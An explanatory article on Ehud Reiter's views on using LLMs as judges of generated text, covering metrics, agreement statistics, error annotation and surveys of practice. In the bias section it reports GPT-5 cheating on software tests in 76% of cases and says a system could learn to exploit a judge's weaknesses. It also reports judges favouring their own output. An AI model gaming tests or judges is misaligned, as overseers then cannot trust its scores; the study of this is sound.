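# Ehud Reiter on using LLMs as evaluators of generated text

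## How generated text is evaluated, and what Reiter expected of LLM judges

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer from data, documents or a prompt. Translation programs, summarisers and chatbots all do it, and their developers need a way to tell whether the texts are good. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used LLM judges to evaluate them. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score a text, rank several texts or list a text's errors.

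Ehud Reiter has written about using LLMs as judges since the practice began. He worked on natural language generation (NLG) at Aberdeen from 1995 until he retired in 2026. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Professor Ehud Reiter* page, he also co-founded the NLG company Arria in 2010 and was its chief scientist for many years. The *Call for Papers* for a symposium that colleagues held in his honour in June 2026 said his influence had arguably been strongest in evaluation. In his June 2024 blog post *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, Reiter argued that LLM judges can take over most of the rating work that researchers give to students and crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). He thought they could take over only some of the error-marking that experts do, and could not measure what a system changes once people use it.

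### Four ways to evaluate a patient summary

Suppose a program turns a night of heart-rate, oxygen and medication records into one paragraph for the doctor coming on shift.

The cheapest way to check the paragraph is a reference-based metric. A doctor writes a summary of the same records, and an algorithm computes how closely the program's version resembles it. BLEU, which dates from 2002 and became the standard in machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. ROUGE does much the same for summarisation. Newer metrics such as BERTScore and BLEURT use neural networks to compare meaning as well as wording, but they still measure resemblance. If the doctor wrote that the heart rate fell at 3 a.m. and soon recovered, and the program wrote that it never recovered, nearly all the words would match even though the program's version was wrong.

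In a rating or ranking evaluation, people read a generated text and give their opinion of it. For example, they rate how far they agree with a statement such as "this text is accurate" on a scale of one to five (a Likert scale), or say which of two summaries is better. The readers in most such studies are students, colleagues or crowdworkers, and few of them have ever had to treat a patient based on a summary.

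Error annotation takes more work, because someone who knows the field, here a doctor, goes through the paragraph and marks each wrong number, omission and misleading phrase, often with a type and a severity. Translation researchers have a well-developed protocol of this kind called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). In *Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides from 2024, Reiter says annotation is more objective than rating, produces higher agreement between annotators, and gives developers better guidance on what to fix.

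In an impact evaluation, researchers measure what changes when the hospital deploys the program, rather than what people think of the text. They might measure how long handovers take or how often doctors choose the right treatment. Task-based studies also measure performance, but in an artificial setting. In Babytalk, a project Reiter worked on, researchers showed doctors computer-written and human-written summaries of patient data, asked them to decide on an intervention, and checked each decision against a trusted answer, or gold standard.

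### How an LLM judge works

A developer can set up an LLM judge with only a prompt, which contains the source material (the night's records), the text to evaluate (the program's paragraph), and an instruction that names a criterion and a scale, such as accuracy from one to five. The model returns a number, or a list of errors if the instruction asks for error annotation instead. The developer repeats this for every text in the test set and compares the average scores of the competing systems.

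Some criteria can be rated without a source text. In one of his slides, Reiter asks ChatGPT to rate the fluency of a single sentence about a cycling trip, and ChatGPT gives it a five. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco et al., 2025) includes a fuller prompt for translation, which contains the evaluation criteria, a scale of 0 to 100, the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation.

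The reference text is optional, which matters a good deal to Reiter's argument. In 2023 he was impressed by a result from the machine translation researchers Kocmi and Federmann. They had found that GPT-3.5 could evaluate translations better than existing metrics could, using straightforward prompts with no worked examples or reference texts. In the hospital case, no doctor would have to write a reference summary first. The developer could also ask separately about accuracy, omissions and readability, whereas BLEU gives a single overall score. Whether the answers can be trusted is a separate question that has to be tested empirically.

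### Predicting real use

Reiter wrote in June 2024 that the aim of evaluation is to assess qualities such as readability, accuracy and usefulness as real users of the system would perceive them. By this standard, one evaluation of a given quality is better than another if it better predicts that quality in real-world use.

Most studies of LLM judges measure whether the judge agrees with some group of human raters. This is different from testing whether the judge predicts real use, because the raters are themselves only a means of predicting it, and possibly a poor one. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, used the medical term "surrogate endpoint" for this kind of stand-in. For example, a trial of an AIDS drug may measure viral load because that is quicker than measuring whether patients live longer or better. The surrogate is useful only if other studies have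 linked it to the outcome.

A judge that agrees well with human raters might be almost no help in predicting how useful a text is, or might predict it much better than the raters do. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with crowdworkers' ratings of the patient summaries, and those ratings correlate at 0.5 with how useful doctors find the summaries on the ward. The judge's scores could then correlate with usefulness at anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. (With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the limits are ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).)

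Reiter says he suspects that an LLM judge may give a more meaningful assessment than crowdworkers or students on the most common criteria, because those raters are unlikely to resemble the system's users. Hardly anybody has run the test he proposes, and there is very little suitable data on whether LLM judges or crowdworkers better predict real use. When Reiter reviewed 34 papers that compared BLEU with human evaluation, only one compared BLEU with people's performance on a task, and none compared it with a system's effect on real users.

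### Why a critic of BLEU welcomed LLM judges

By 2023 Reiter had been complaining about BLEU for almost twenty years. His systematic 2018 review collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation. It graded them on a scheme derived from a German medical institute's rules for surrogate endpoints, with 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything less as low. The correlations were mostly medium or high only for comparisons of whole translation systems, which supports BLEU for its original purpose of helping developers weed out bad ideas. They were poor for individual translations, and poor throughout for NLG outside translation.

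The correlations were also unstable. At WMT, an annual machine translation competition, the correlation for German-to-English news ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013, and for English-to-German it was −0.43 in 2009. Because the correlation varied this much on nearly the same task, it could not be relied on to hold for a new one. Reiter continued to criticize BLEU on his blog, warning in 2018 that it and related metrics do not detect hallucination (invented or incorrect content) well, and asking in 2020 why the field was still using an 18-year-old metric.

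The arrival of LLMs led Reiter (2024) to argue further, in *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs*, that scoring a text by its similarity to a human-written one makes no sense if the text may be better. Many reference texts are written by crowdworkers or overworked novices. If a tired junior doctor wrote the reference summary and forgot a change of medication, a program that mentions the change loses marks for it. He made an exception for cases where the experimenter can show that the references are very good.

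Reiter welcomed LLM judges because they needed no reference text and might displace BLEU simply by being new and exciting. In a May blog post, *Future of NLG evaluation*, Reiter (2023) hoped LLMs would provide the "shock" that two decades of argument had not. But he also described a webinar at which an OpenAI speaker called GPT-4 the best way to evaluate GPT-4's outputs after only eyeballing a few examples. Reiter wrote that GPT-4 might well be an excellent evaluation tool, but someone had to check where it matched high-quality human evaluation and which problems it missed. He also wanted judges built on fixed models, since nobody can replicate an experiment on a model that its vendor keeps changing.

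### The forecast for 2025, and what happened

In the same post, Reiter sketched how NLG evaluation might look by 2025. Researchers would do most automatic evaluation with LLMs, using a few standard, carefully validated combinations of model and prompt, mostly with fixed models. BLEU and ROUGE would be "ancient history". Prestigious papers would be expected to include carefully designed and executed human evaluations, with annotation and task-based studies largely replacing Likert scales. After publication, authors would answer questions about their experiments in formal discussion forums. He added that he might be naive.

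In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter (2025) judged that evaluation techniques had improved a lot. LLM judges, used carefully, could often predict real-world utility to some extent, and the best human evaluations now relied on domain experts marking errors. But he was concerned that most NLP researchers he dealt with were hostile to replication, that impact evaluation was still almost unheard of, and that LLM vendors had gained influence over how academics evaluate systems. His review describes the best work he knew of. Surveys of published papers, which show what researchers typically do, match the forecast for 2025 less well.

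Reiter was right about the rise of LLM judges. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), an analysis of 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, found that their use had overtaken human evaluation. LLMs classified the papers, and on a sample of 110 they matched human readers 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge and 90% on whether it used human evaluation. Uptake varied greatly by task. More than 40% of dialogue papers used a judge in 2025, while machine translation researchers had barely started using them.

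Most machine translation papers still used BLEU in 2025, though its share had fallen from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8%, and ROUGE was still one of the two dominant metrics in summarisation. Careful validation had not become routine: of the 679 NLG papers that used an LLM judge, 254 (37%) explicitly compared it with human judgments. As for fixed models, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) found in *Never Truly Out of Fashion* that roughly half of the papers using a judge and no human evaluation relied on OpenAI models available only through the company's own service.

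Surveys disagree about whether human evaluation has become less common. Schmidtová and colleagues searched 24,291 NLG papers for phrases that indicate human evaluation and found it in 34% to 42% of each year's papers since 2018, with no significant trend over the past decade. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covered only long-form generation, excluding translation, and found that the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

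Much of the conflict probably comes from what each team counted. Over half of the larger collection is machine translation, which has its own evaluation practices. The number of long-form papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while the number with human evaluation almost doubled, from 446 to 872, so their share fell. By either team's count, human evaluation did not become a requirement for every serious paper.

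The evidence that LLM judges caused the decline in human evaluation is weak. After adjusting for year, task and conference, *Order in the Evaluation Court* found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation. Judges could still be replacing some human evaluation, since thorough researchers may be more likely to use both. Of the papers with LLM judges that Schmidtová and colleagues found, 38.6% reported no human evaluation, and the counts in *Order in the Evaluation Court* imply about 36%.

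Reiter's forecast was least accurate about which kinds of human evaluation would be used. Marking of error spans did spread, from 3.7% of papers with human evaluation in 2015 to 8.0% in 2025. But Likert ratings, which he expected to fade, rose from 13.8% to 28.7% over the same decade and became the most common method. Post-editing, where someone corrects a draft, is the most common task-based evaluation according to Reiter, and it fell from a peak of 28.6% around 2014–2015 to 6.1%. These figures come from keyword searches, so they probably undercount every method, but undercounting is unlikely to have reversed the trends.

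Evaluations also show little of the hoped-for care in design. Only around half of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined gave the guidelines their evaluators worked from, or justified the qualities they chose to measure, even though the study's coders gave credit for any information at all. Reiter reported in 2025 that formal monitoring of whether authors answer questions after publication "remains unheard of in NLP venues".

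In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) observes that LLM judges seem to work well in some cases and not in others, and that many researchers use them without checking which case applies. He has also changed his date for impact evaluation becoming much more common to 2036, though even then he expects most studies to use something simpler and cheaper.

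## When LLM judgments agree with human ones

### The argument about crowdworker ratings

Reiter's main reason for replacing crowdworkers and students with LLMs is that the human ratings are weak. He made a first version of this argument in May 2023, when he suggested that LLM judges would replace lower-quality human evaluations, such as most studies that ask crowdworkers for Likert ratings. He gave his reasons in a June 2024 post.

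Many of these studies are poorly designed or carried out, and Reiter considers those definitely worse than an LLM judge. Even a careful study only collects opinions from people unlikely to resemble the system's users, so he thinks an LLM judge may do better on the most common criteria. He makes an exception for subtler criteria such as trust and safety, if representative users or experts do the rating.

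Reiter presents the last step of this argument, that LLM judges predict real use better than crowdworkers do, only as a suspicion. He reports no experiment that shows it, and the earlier steps don't establish it, because crowdworkers could be poor predictors without LLMs being any better. Agreement between LLMs and crowdworkers wouldn't settle the matter either, since Reiter's test is how well a judge predicts real use.

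In 2026 Reiter added that crowdworkers may cheat by having an LLM do the rating. A researcher who finds that an LLM judge agrees with crowdworkers may therefore be comparing one LLM with another.

### LLM judges and conflicting human studies

There is good evidence that human evaluations can go wrong. In the ReproNLP shared tasks, teams repeat published human evaluations under closely matched conditions, and sometimes two teams repeating the same evaluation get opposite results. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) examined three studies where one repetition strongly agreed with the original and the other strongly disagreed. The organisers had no way to tell which repetition to believe.

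Huidrom and Belz gave the human raters' task to panels of three or four LLMs, then correlated each panel's average scores for the competing systems with the human scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means they move in opposite directions.

| What the raters judged | Systems compared | Original and contradicting repetition | LLM panels and original | LLM panels and contradicting repetition |
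|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fact-check explanations | 3 | −0.54 | 0.84 to 0.99 | −0.66 to 0.01 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | 0.01 | 0.89 to 0.97 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | 5 | −0.57 | 0.96 to 0.98 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
| Repetition in basketball reports | 5 | −0.62 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.62 to −0.48 |
| Grammaticality of basketball reports | 5 | −0.42 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

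The panels agreed with the original study each time, though less clearly on grammaticality. Huidrom and Belz suspect that the odd results come from mistakes in the analysis. In the meeting study, a coding error may have broken the link between texts and scores. In the basketball study, someone may have flipped the sign of the scores, since the system that the original raters ranked last came first.

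This result is useful for Reiter's premise about badly executed studies because it suggests that LLM judges can help catch them. But the evidence is limited. A correlation over three systems can be high by chance, and the nine panels in the meeting study all drew on the same six models, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it seems. No one measured whether the original ratings or the LLMs' ratings predicted what real users would think.

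### Raw agreement, kappa and correlation

When humans and LLM judges sort texts into categories, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts they put in the same category. This percentage can be very misleading when most texts fall into one category. Suppose a human and an LLM judge each read 100 patient summaries, each calls 90 good and 10 bad, and they agree on 84.

| | Judge says good | Judge says bad |
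|---|---|---|
| **Human says good** | 82 | 8 |
| **Human says bad** | 8 | 2 |

An agreement rate of 84% sounds respectable. But two raters who each picked 10 summaries at random to call bad would agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge found only two of the ten bad summaries. A judge that called every summary good would have higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of zero.

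For ratings on a scale, researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two raters rank the texts. But an LLM judge that scores every text one point too high can still correlate perfectly with the human.

For JUDGE-BENCH, the broadest early test of LLM judges, Bavaresco and colleagues collected 20 datasets of human judgments, with over 70,000 items, and prompted 11 models to reproduce the judgments, using the human raters' instructions where available. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 and ranged from −0.24 on a set of safety judgments, where it did worse than chance, to 0.84 on a test of instruction following. On graded ratings, its Spearman correlation averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.17 for one set of translations to 0.82 for mathematical reasoning.

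The difficulty of the tasks does not fully explain this spread. For recipes, GPT-4o correlated better with the pooled human ratings (0.78) than a typical single rater did (0.65). For one set of chatbot conversations, its kappa was 0.05, while a single rater reached 0.58. Models had trouble with safety partly because they often refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a judgment.

Two patterns in JUDGE-BENCH bear on Reiter's argument. On graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. This supports the idea that LLMs can replace crowdworkers, but it is some evidence against the idea that they are better than crowdworkers, assuming that experts' judgments are closer to what real users need. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and LLMs both rely on surface features. The models also agreed with people less about machine-generated text,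 which is what NLG researchers want them to judge, than about human writing.

The models in that study date from 2024, and later ones are better at some kinds of judging. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers, including models released up to March 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. It used three benchmarks on which a judge picks the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, where the reference is human experts' preferences, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

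Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to the correction for chance, but that can't explain all of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (A, B or a tie), and they take chance agreement to be about a third, so raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.775. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of only about 65%. The 85% figure excludes every comparison that the human called a tie, while the kappa figure apparently includes them. Much of the gap probably comes from comparisons where the human saw no difference but the LLM judge chose a winner.

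Results depended heavily on the benchmark. On JudgeBench (not the same as JUDGE-BENCH), which has objectively correct answers, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.875. GPT-4o scored 0.31 there and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, but on MT-Bench they were almost level, at 0.45 and 0.46. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Repeatability did not guarantee quality. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when rerun, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29. Norman and colleagues limited or switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models might do better in normal use.

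### The alternative annotator test

These numbers don't show how much agreement is enough. Human experts may do no better than a kappa of 0.48, even though it looks poor. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that the experts in their sample of 120 MT-Bench items agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The judges in the 2026 audit agreed with experts about as well.

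Calderon and colleagues propose comparing the LLM with individual annotators instead of setting a threshold. A researcher needs at least three people to annotate the same 50 to 100 items, and then:

1. Sets one annotator aside, and checks for each item whether the LLM or that person is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
2. Works out the share of items on which the LLM was at least as close, and the share on which the person was.
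3. Subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Tests whether the LLM's share is significantly larger than what remains. If so, the LLM has beaten that annotator.
5. Repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

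If the LLM is at least as close on 80% of items and a doctor on 85%, the expert allowance lowers the doctor's share to 65%, so the LLM can win despite being slightly worse. Researchers who care more about quality than cost can choose a smaller allowance.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs passed the test with some kind of prompt. GPT-4o passed on three of the four datasets that crowdworkers had annotated. This fits Reiter's view only loosely, because those three involved labelling word associations and restaurant reviews, not rating generated text. On SummEval, a set of expert ratings of summaries, no model passed without worked examples in the prompt. When Calderon and colleagues split the ratings by criterion, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency, so a developer who wants to replace raters would have to run the test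 separately for each criterion.

The test also doesn't check whether the annotators are good judges. Many researchers want to know whether an LLM can replace a crowdworker, and an LLM that passes against three crowdworkers is a reasonable substitute for a fourth. But if the crowdworkers' judgments are a poor guide to what doctors find useful, the LLM's may be too.

### From ratings to error annotation

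Reiter thinks LLMs can only partly replace people in error annotation, because somebody has to work out what the errors are before an LLM can look for them. He wrote that researchers can hand annotation to an LLM only when they have an excellent understanding of the process and of what they expect to find. So domain experts have to do the annotation first, to develop the protocol and get experience with it.

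Machine translation researchers have already done this with MQM. Professional translators mark the errors in a translation, and a formula weights them by severity to produce a score, where lower is better. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the standard version, in which a major error counts 5, a minor one 1, and a punctuation error 0.1. If a translated leaflet has "before meals" instead of "after meals" in its instructions for taking a tablet, one awkward phrase and a misplaced comma, its score is 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1.

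In *MQM shows the power of a gold-standard evaluation*, Reiter (2024) called MQM the first evaluation method he had seen in text generation that felt like a true gold standard. Because translation researchers trust it, they can use it to check cheaper methods, including LLM judges. He and Craig Thomson had proposed a similar protocol for texts generated from data, but few people adopted it.

He also pointed out that MQM does not work everywhere. Literary translators deliberately add and leave out material to suit readers of the target language, and MQM counts these choices as errors. An LLM that followed the protocol perfectly would make the same mistake.

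In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), the study that had impressed Reiter, Kocmi and Federmann asked GPT models only for a single quality score and tested the method on three language pairs. Later that year, in *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), they prompted GPT-4 to mark translation errors using MQM. The prompt contains the source and the translation, a list of error types, definitions of critical, major and minor errors, and three worked examples that are the same for every language. GPT-4 returns a list of errors with their types and severities, and it needs no reference translation.

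Getting this to work took some knowledge of MQM. An early version of the prompt had a category for errors of local convention, such as currency formats, and GPT-3.5 put 32% of all the errors it marked there. It once marked the word "euros" as an error in a correct translation from Czech. Kocmi and Federmann recognised that the model was misusing the category and removed it.

At the WMT competition in 2023, GEMBA-MQM ranked 96.5% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as human experts, the highest figure of any metric, compared with 85.9% for BLEU. Reiter reported this as the best correlation with high-quality human evaluation, but that is true only for ranking whole systems. On a broader measure that also covered scores for individual passages, GEMBA-MQM was in the third-ranked group. Ranking systems is easier because many of a judge's mistakes on single passages cancel out in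 the average. Kocmi and Federmann themselves advised caution because GPT-4 was a proprietary model that OpenAI could change at any time.

### Translation judges in 2025 and 2026

The same split showed up at WMT in 2025. As Almaghout and colleagues summarise the results, LLM-based metrics were the best at ranking systems, but simpler similarity metrics beat them on individual passages. Finding the exact location of errors was the hardest task. The best LLM judges had F1 scores of 9% to 13% on it, against 47% for human annotators. (F1 combines the share of true errors that an annotator finds with the share of the annotator's marks that are correct.)

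Almaghout and colleagues, who include Federmann, then ran their own tests in 2026 with four LLMs. On major errors in the 2023 WMT data, the models had F1 scores of 0.31 to 0.43, fairly close to the 0.45 for one human checked against another. They did much worse on minor errors, scoring 0.12 to 0.17 against 0.33 for humans. Minor errors matter more as translation improves, because they are increasingly the only difference between the best systems. Almaghout and colleagues conclude that LLMs are not yet a reliable substitute for human evaluation, but they found the human annotators unreliable too. For nearly all the language pairs and types of text they tested, agreement between annotators was below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

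In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) got much better results in the same month. They had three professional linguists annotate each of 600 English–Russian translations, used two linguists' annotations as the reference, and compared the third's with those of other human annotators and LLM judges.

| Annotator | F1 for marking errors (%) | Serious errors found (%) |
|---|---|---|
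| Professional linguist | 45.5 | 65.3 |
| Bilingual annotator without translation training | 42.8 | 55.7 |
| Annotator from the WMT competition | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt | 31.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with Popov and colleagues' prompt | 48.7 | 74.7 |
| Three LLMs, with a further LLM call to merge their answers | 52.1 | 82.0 |

The best LLM judges matched the linguists at marking errors, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. They were less accurate than the linguists when using those errors to decide which of two translations was better (69.3% correct against 75.3%).

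These results weaken Reiter's claim that LLMs can only partly replace expert annotators, at least for this language pair, since the LLM could take over a good deal of the marking once experts had provided annotations. But they support his reason for the claim, which is that the experts have to come first. The same model did far worse with the 2023 prompt than with one that Popov and colleagues had developed against expert annotations. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.2, worked examples helped consistently only when several linguists had agreed on the annotations in them. Examples from the WMT competition's own annotators made the judge worse than having no examples.

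The two 2026 studies conflict less than they seem to. Almaghout and colleagues used one prompt without examples, mostly switched reasoning off, and did not test the strongest models of the time. Popov and colleagues tuned their judges carefully and compared them directly with several experts for one pair of widely used languages. A stronger model and a better prompt would probably have raised the scores in the first study, though not necessarily for every language.

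Egyptian Arabic was the worst case that Almaghout and colleagues found. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The prompt required a score of zero for these translations, and the human annotators consistently gave them zero. The LLMs gave them high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. Reiter had named conformance to a dialect as one of the criteria that matter in his own projects but that MQM does not capture, because it focuses on accuracy and fluency.

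A developer could easily miss this failure after validating a judge on English–Russian and then reusing it for Egyptian Arabic, which is why Reiter's 2026 complaint about unchecked judges matters.

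## Bias, circularity and contamination in LLM judging

A developer who has checked an LLM judge against human ratings can still get misleading scores from it later. The judge may be scoring its own output, or developers may have built their systems to score well with it. Judging can also leak test data to the vendor, the supposedly human ratings may come from LLMs, and the vendor may withdraw the model. These problems need different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse.

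### A model judging its own output

Reiter wrote in June 2024 that nobody should ask an LLM to evaluate its own output, so GPT-4 should not judge text that GPT-4 wrote. This is stricter than his position in 2023, when he criticized an OpenAI speaker for recommending this practice but objected only to the lack of evidence.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own texts may actually be better than the others it scores. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) both make this point. Researchers need an independent measure of quality, such as human scores, before they can attribute a model's higher scores for its own texts to bias.

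Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got round the difficulty by using tasks where a program can check the answers. Twelve LLMs followed instructions such as "no commas" or wrote code that had to pass a set of tests. Each LLM then judged all twelve models' answers, one requirement at a time. Pombal and colleagues looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and calculated:

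self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of those of other models has a ratio of 1.5. On the coding task, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. On the simpler instructions, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

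GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed bad code, but when it did, the code was disproportionately its own. Its coding errors may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15. Some of the remaining gap may arise because a model that misreads a problem when writing code misreads it again when judging, which inflates its score just as favoritism would.

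The same study included a medical chat benchmark, HealthBench, which is closer to ordinary NLG. No program can check whether medical advice is well communicated, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges from different model families as the reference. After allowing for how generous each judge was overall, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B almost 11 points. The two Llama 4 models showed no such bias, and were less likely to overlook their own failures than those of other models.

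Using a judge from another family avoids direct self-preference, but the new judge can have biases of its own. Gemma 3 27B scored GPT-5's medical answers 7.5 points too low, a bigger error than GPT-5 made when scoring its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them only about 2 points too high. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that families are not fully independent, because their training data overlap. They recommend a panel of LLMs that decides by majority vote and leaves out any judge related to the system under test.

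Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of judges from five model families on the simple instructions and found that it reduced self-preference without eliminating it. But they let each model vote on its own answers, so Dietz and colleagues' version might do better. A developer can also have judges assess each answer separately, since self-preference was much stronger when they picked the better of two.

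### Systems tuned to please the judge

An LLM judge can also overrate text that a different model wrote, because of what researchers call circularity. Suppose the hospital's program drafts ten summaries for each patient and uses an LLM to pick the best one. If the developer then evaluates the program with the same LLM, the program will score well because it kept only the summaries that LLM rated highest.

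Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, demonstrated the problem at TREC, an evaluation programme for search systems. Seventy-five systems ranked passages by relevance to a set of queries in 2024, and an LLM judge called Umbrela assessed the results. Among the top 60 systems, Umbrela and human assessors disagreed about which system was better in only 8% of pairs. Other researchers had concluded from the TREC results that Umbrela could replace the humans.

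Clarke and Dietz's team had entered a system designed to exploit this kind of judge. It collected the top passages from 15 ordinary searches, had GPT-4o grade them for relevance and compare the best ones in pairs, and ranked them by GPT-4o's preferences. Umbrela placed the system 5th, while human assessors placed it 28th. The team needed only another LLM with a similar published prompt, not Umbrela itself. This was a single system, and humans had assessed only 27 of the 301 queries, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

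Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used Umbrela to reorder its results before Umbrela judged them. Disagreement with the human assessors rose from 8% to 18% of pairs, and among the top five systems the two rankings disagreed more often than they agreed. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 according to Umbrela, but only 0.68 to 0.72 according to the humans. This is close to a worst case, since the simulated systems reordered their results using the same labels that were later used to grade them.

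Reordering with Umbrela did improve the results, according to the human assessors. So developers have a legitimate reason to put a judge inside their systems, and they can make its scores meaningless without intending to cheat. An NLG developer can cause the same problem by using a judge's scores to choose among drafts or to train a system, though the scores may be inflated more or less than in search.

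Reiter's closest argument, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025), is about benchmarks rather than judges. He argues that a machine learning system will cheat if cheating is the most effective way to get a high score. He cites an experiment in which researchers wrote software tests that a program could pass only by cheating, and GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. A system trained on a judge's scores could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses in the same way.

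A panel of judges helps with self-preference but is a poor remedy here. Dietz (2026), in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, argues that developers can build anything the evaluator uses into their systems, including a whole panel. Dietz proposes collecting new human judgments of the current systems in every round of evaluation.

In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, Dietz also recommends having experts write down the facts a good answer must contain and using the LLM only to check for them. For the patient summary, a doctor might list the drop in heart rate at 3 a.m. and the change of medication. This fits Reiter's view that experts must work out what to look for before an LLM can take over.

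### Leaking test data through the judge

In a July 2024 slide, Reiter tries to show that judging can leak test data. He asks ChatGPT what he did on 20 June 2024, and it wrongly answers that he published a blog post. He then asks it to rate the fluency of a sentence saying that he cycled from Glasgow to Symington that day. When he repeats the first question, ChatGPT answers correctly.

This probably shows only that ChatGPT used earlier messages in the conversation. A chatbot receives those messages along with each new question, so if Reiter asked all three questions in one conversation, the answer was already in its input. To show that the model had learned the fact, he would have needed to ask in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off.

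Using an LLM as a judge can contaminate test data, because vendors may train later models on what users type. Suppose a researcher pastes a doctor's reference summary into ChatGPT and asks how well a generated summary compares with it. If the vendor trains its next model on that conversation, the model may score higher than it should when tested on the same patient's records. Reiter (2024), in *I'm very worried about data contamination*, points out that one careless researcher can spoil a dataset for a careful one this way.

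On another slide, Reiter says that 42% of surveyed papers from ACL, NeurIPS and similar conferences "suffer from data contamination". His source, *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024), supports a narrower claim. Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 212 papers, two-thirds of them preprints, that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by October 2023. In 90 of these (42%), the researchers had used ChatGPT's web interface, and OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the data they entered. The review did not establish that OpenAI had done so, or that any paper's results were wrong.

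Reiter had drawn this distinction four months earlier, when he wrote that how often data leaks is a different issue from how often experiments are compromised. The 42% also covers every use of ChatGPT in the papers, not just its use as a judge. But several papers included the correct answers in their prompts, which Balloccu and colleagues consider the worst kind of leak. The answers were there either as examples or so that ChatGPT could judge texts against them.

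The simplest precaution is to use a service whose terms rule out training on customers' data. OpenAI's programming interface (API) had such terms from March 2023, and most of the leaks happened before researchers could use the API. A researcher can also run an open model locally. Reiter advises using test data that has never been online, such as results from school sports matches for a program that writes match reports. Such data matters more now that many models can search the web while answering. However, keeping test data private makes experiments harder to repeat. Impact evaluation avoids contamination altogether.

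### Crowdworkers who use LLMs

Reiter warned in 2026 that crowdworkers may have an LLM do the rating. He cited *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), for which Asher, Gold and colleagues recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants in three studies on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, in mid-2025. About 9% gave written answers that they had apparently pasted in or that their recorded keystrokes could not have produced.

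This is only indirect evidence about ratings of generated text. The participants were writing open-ended answers, where an LLM saves a lot of effort, whereas a rater only has to click a number. But a rater who has to read a long report first may also be tempted to use an LLM, and keystroke records would reveal little about such a rater.

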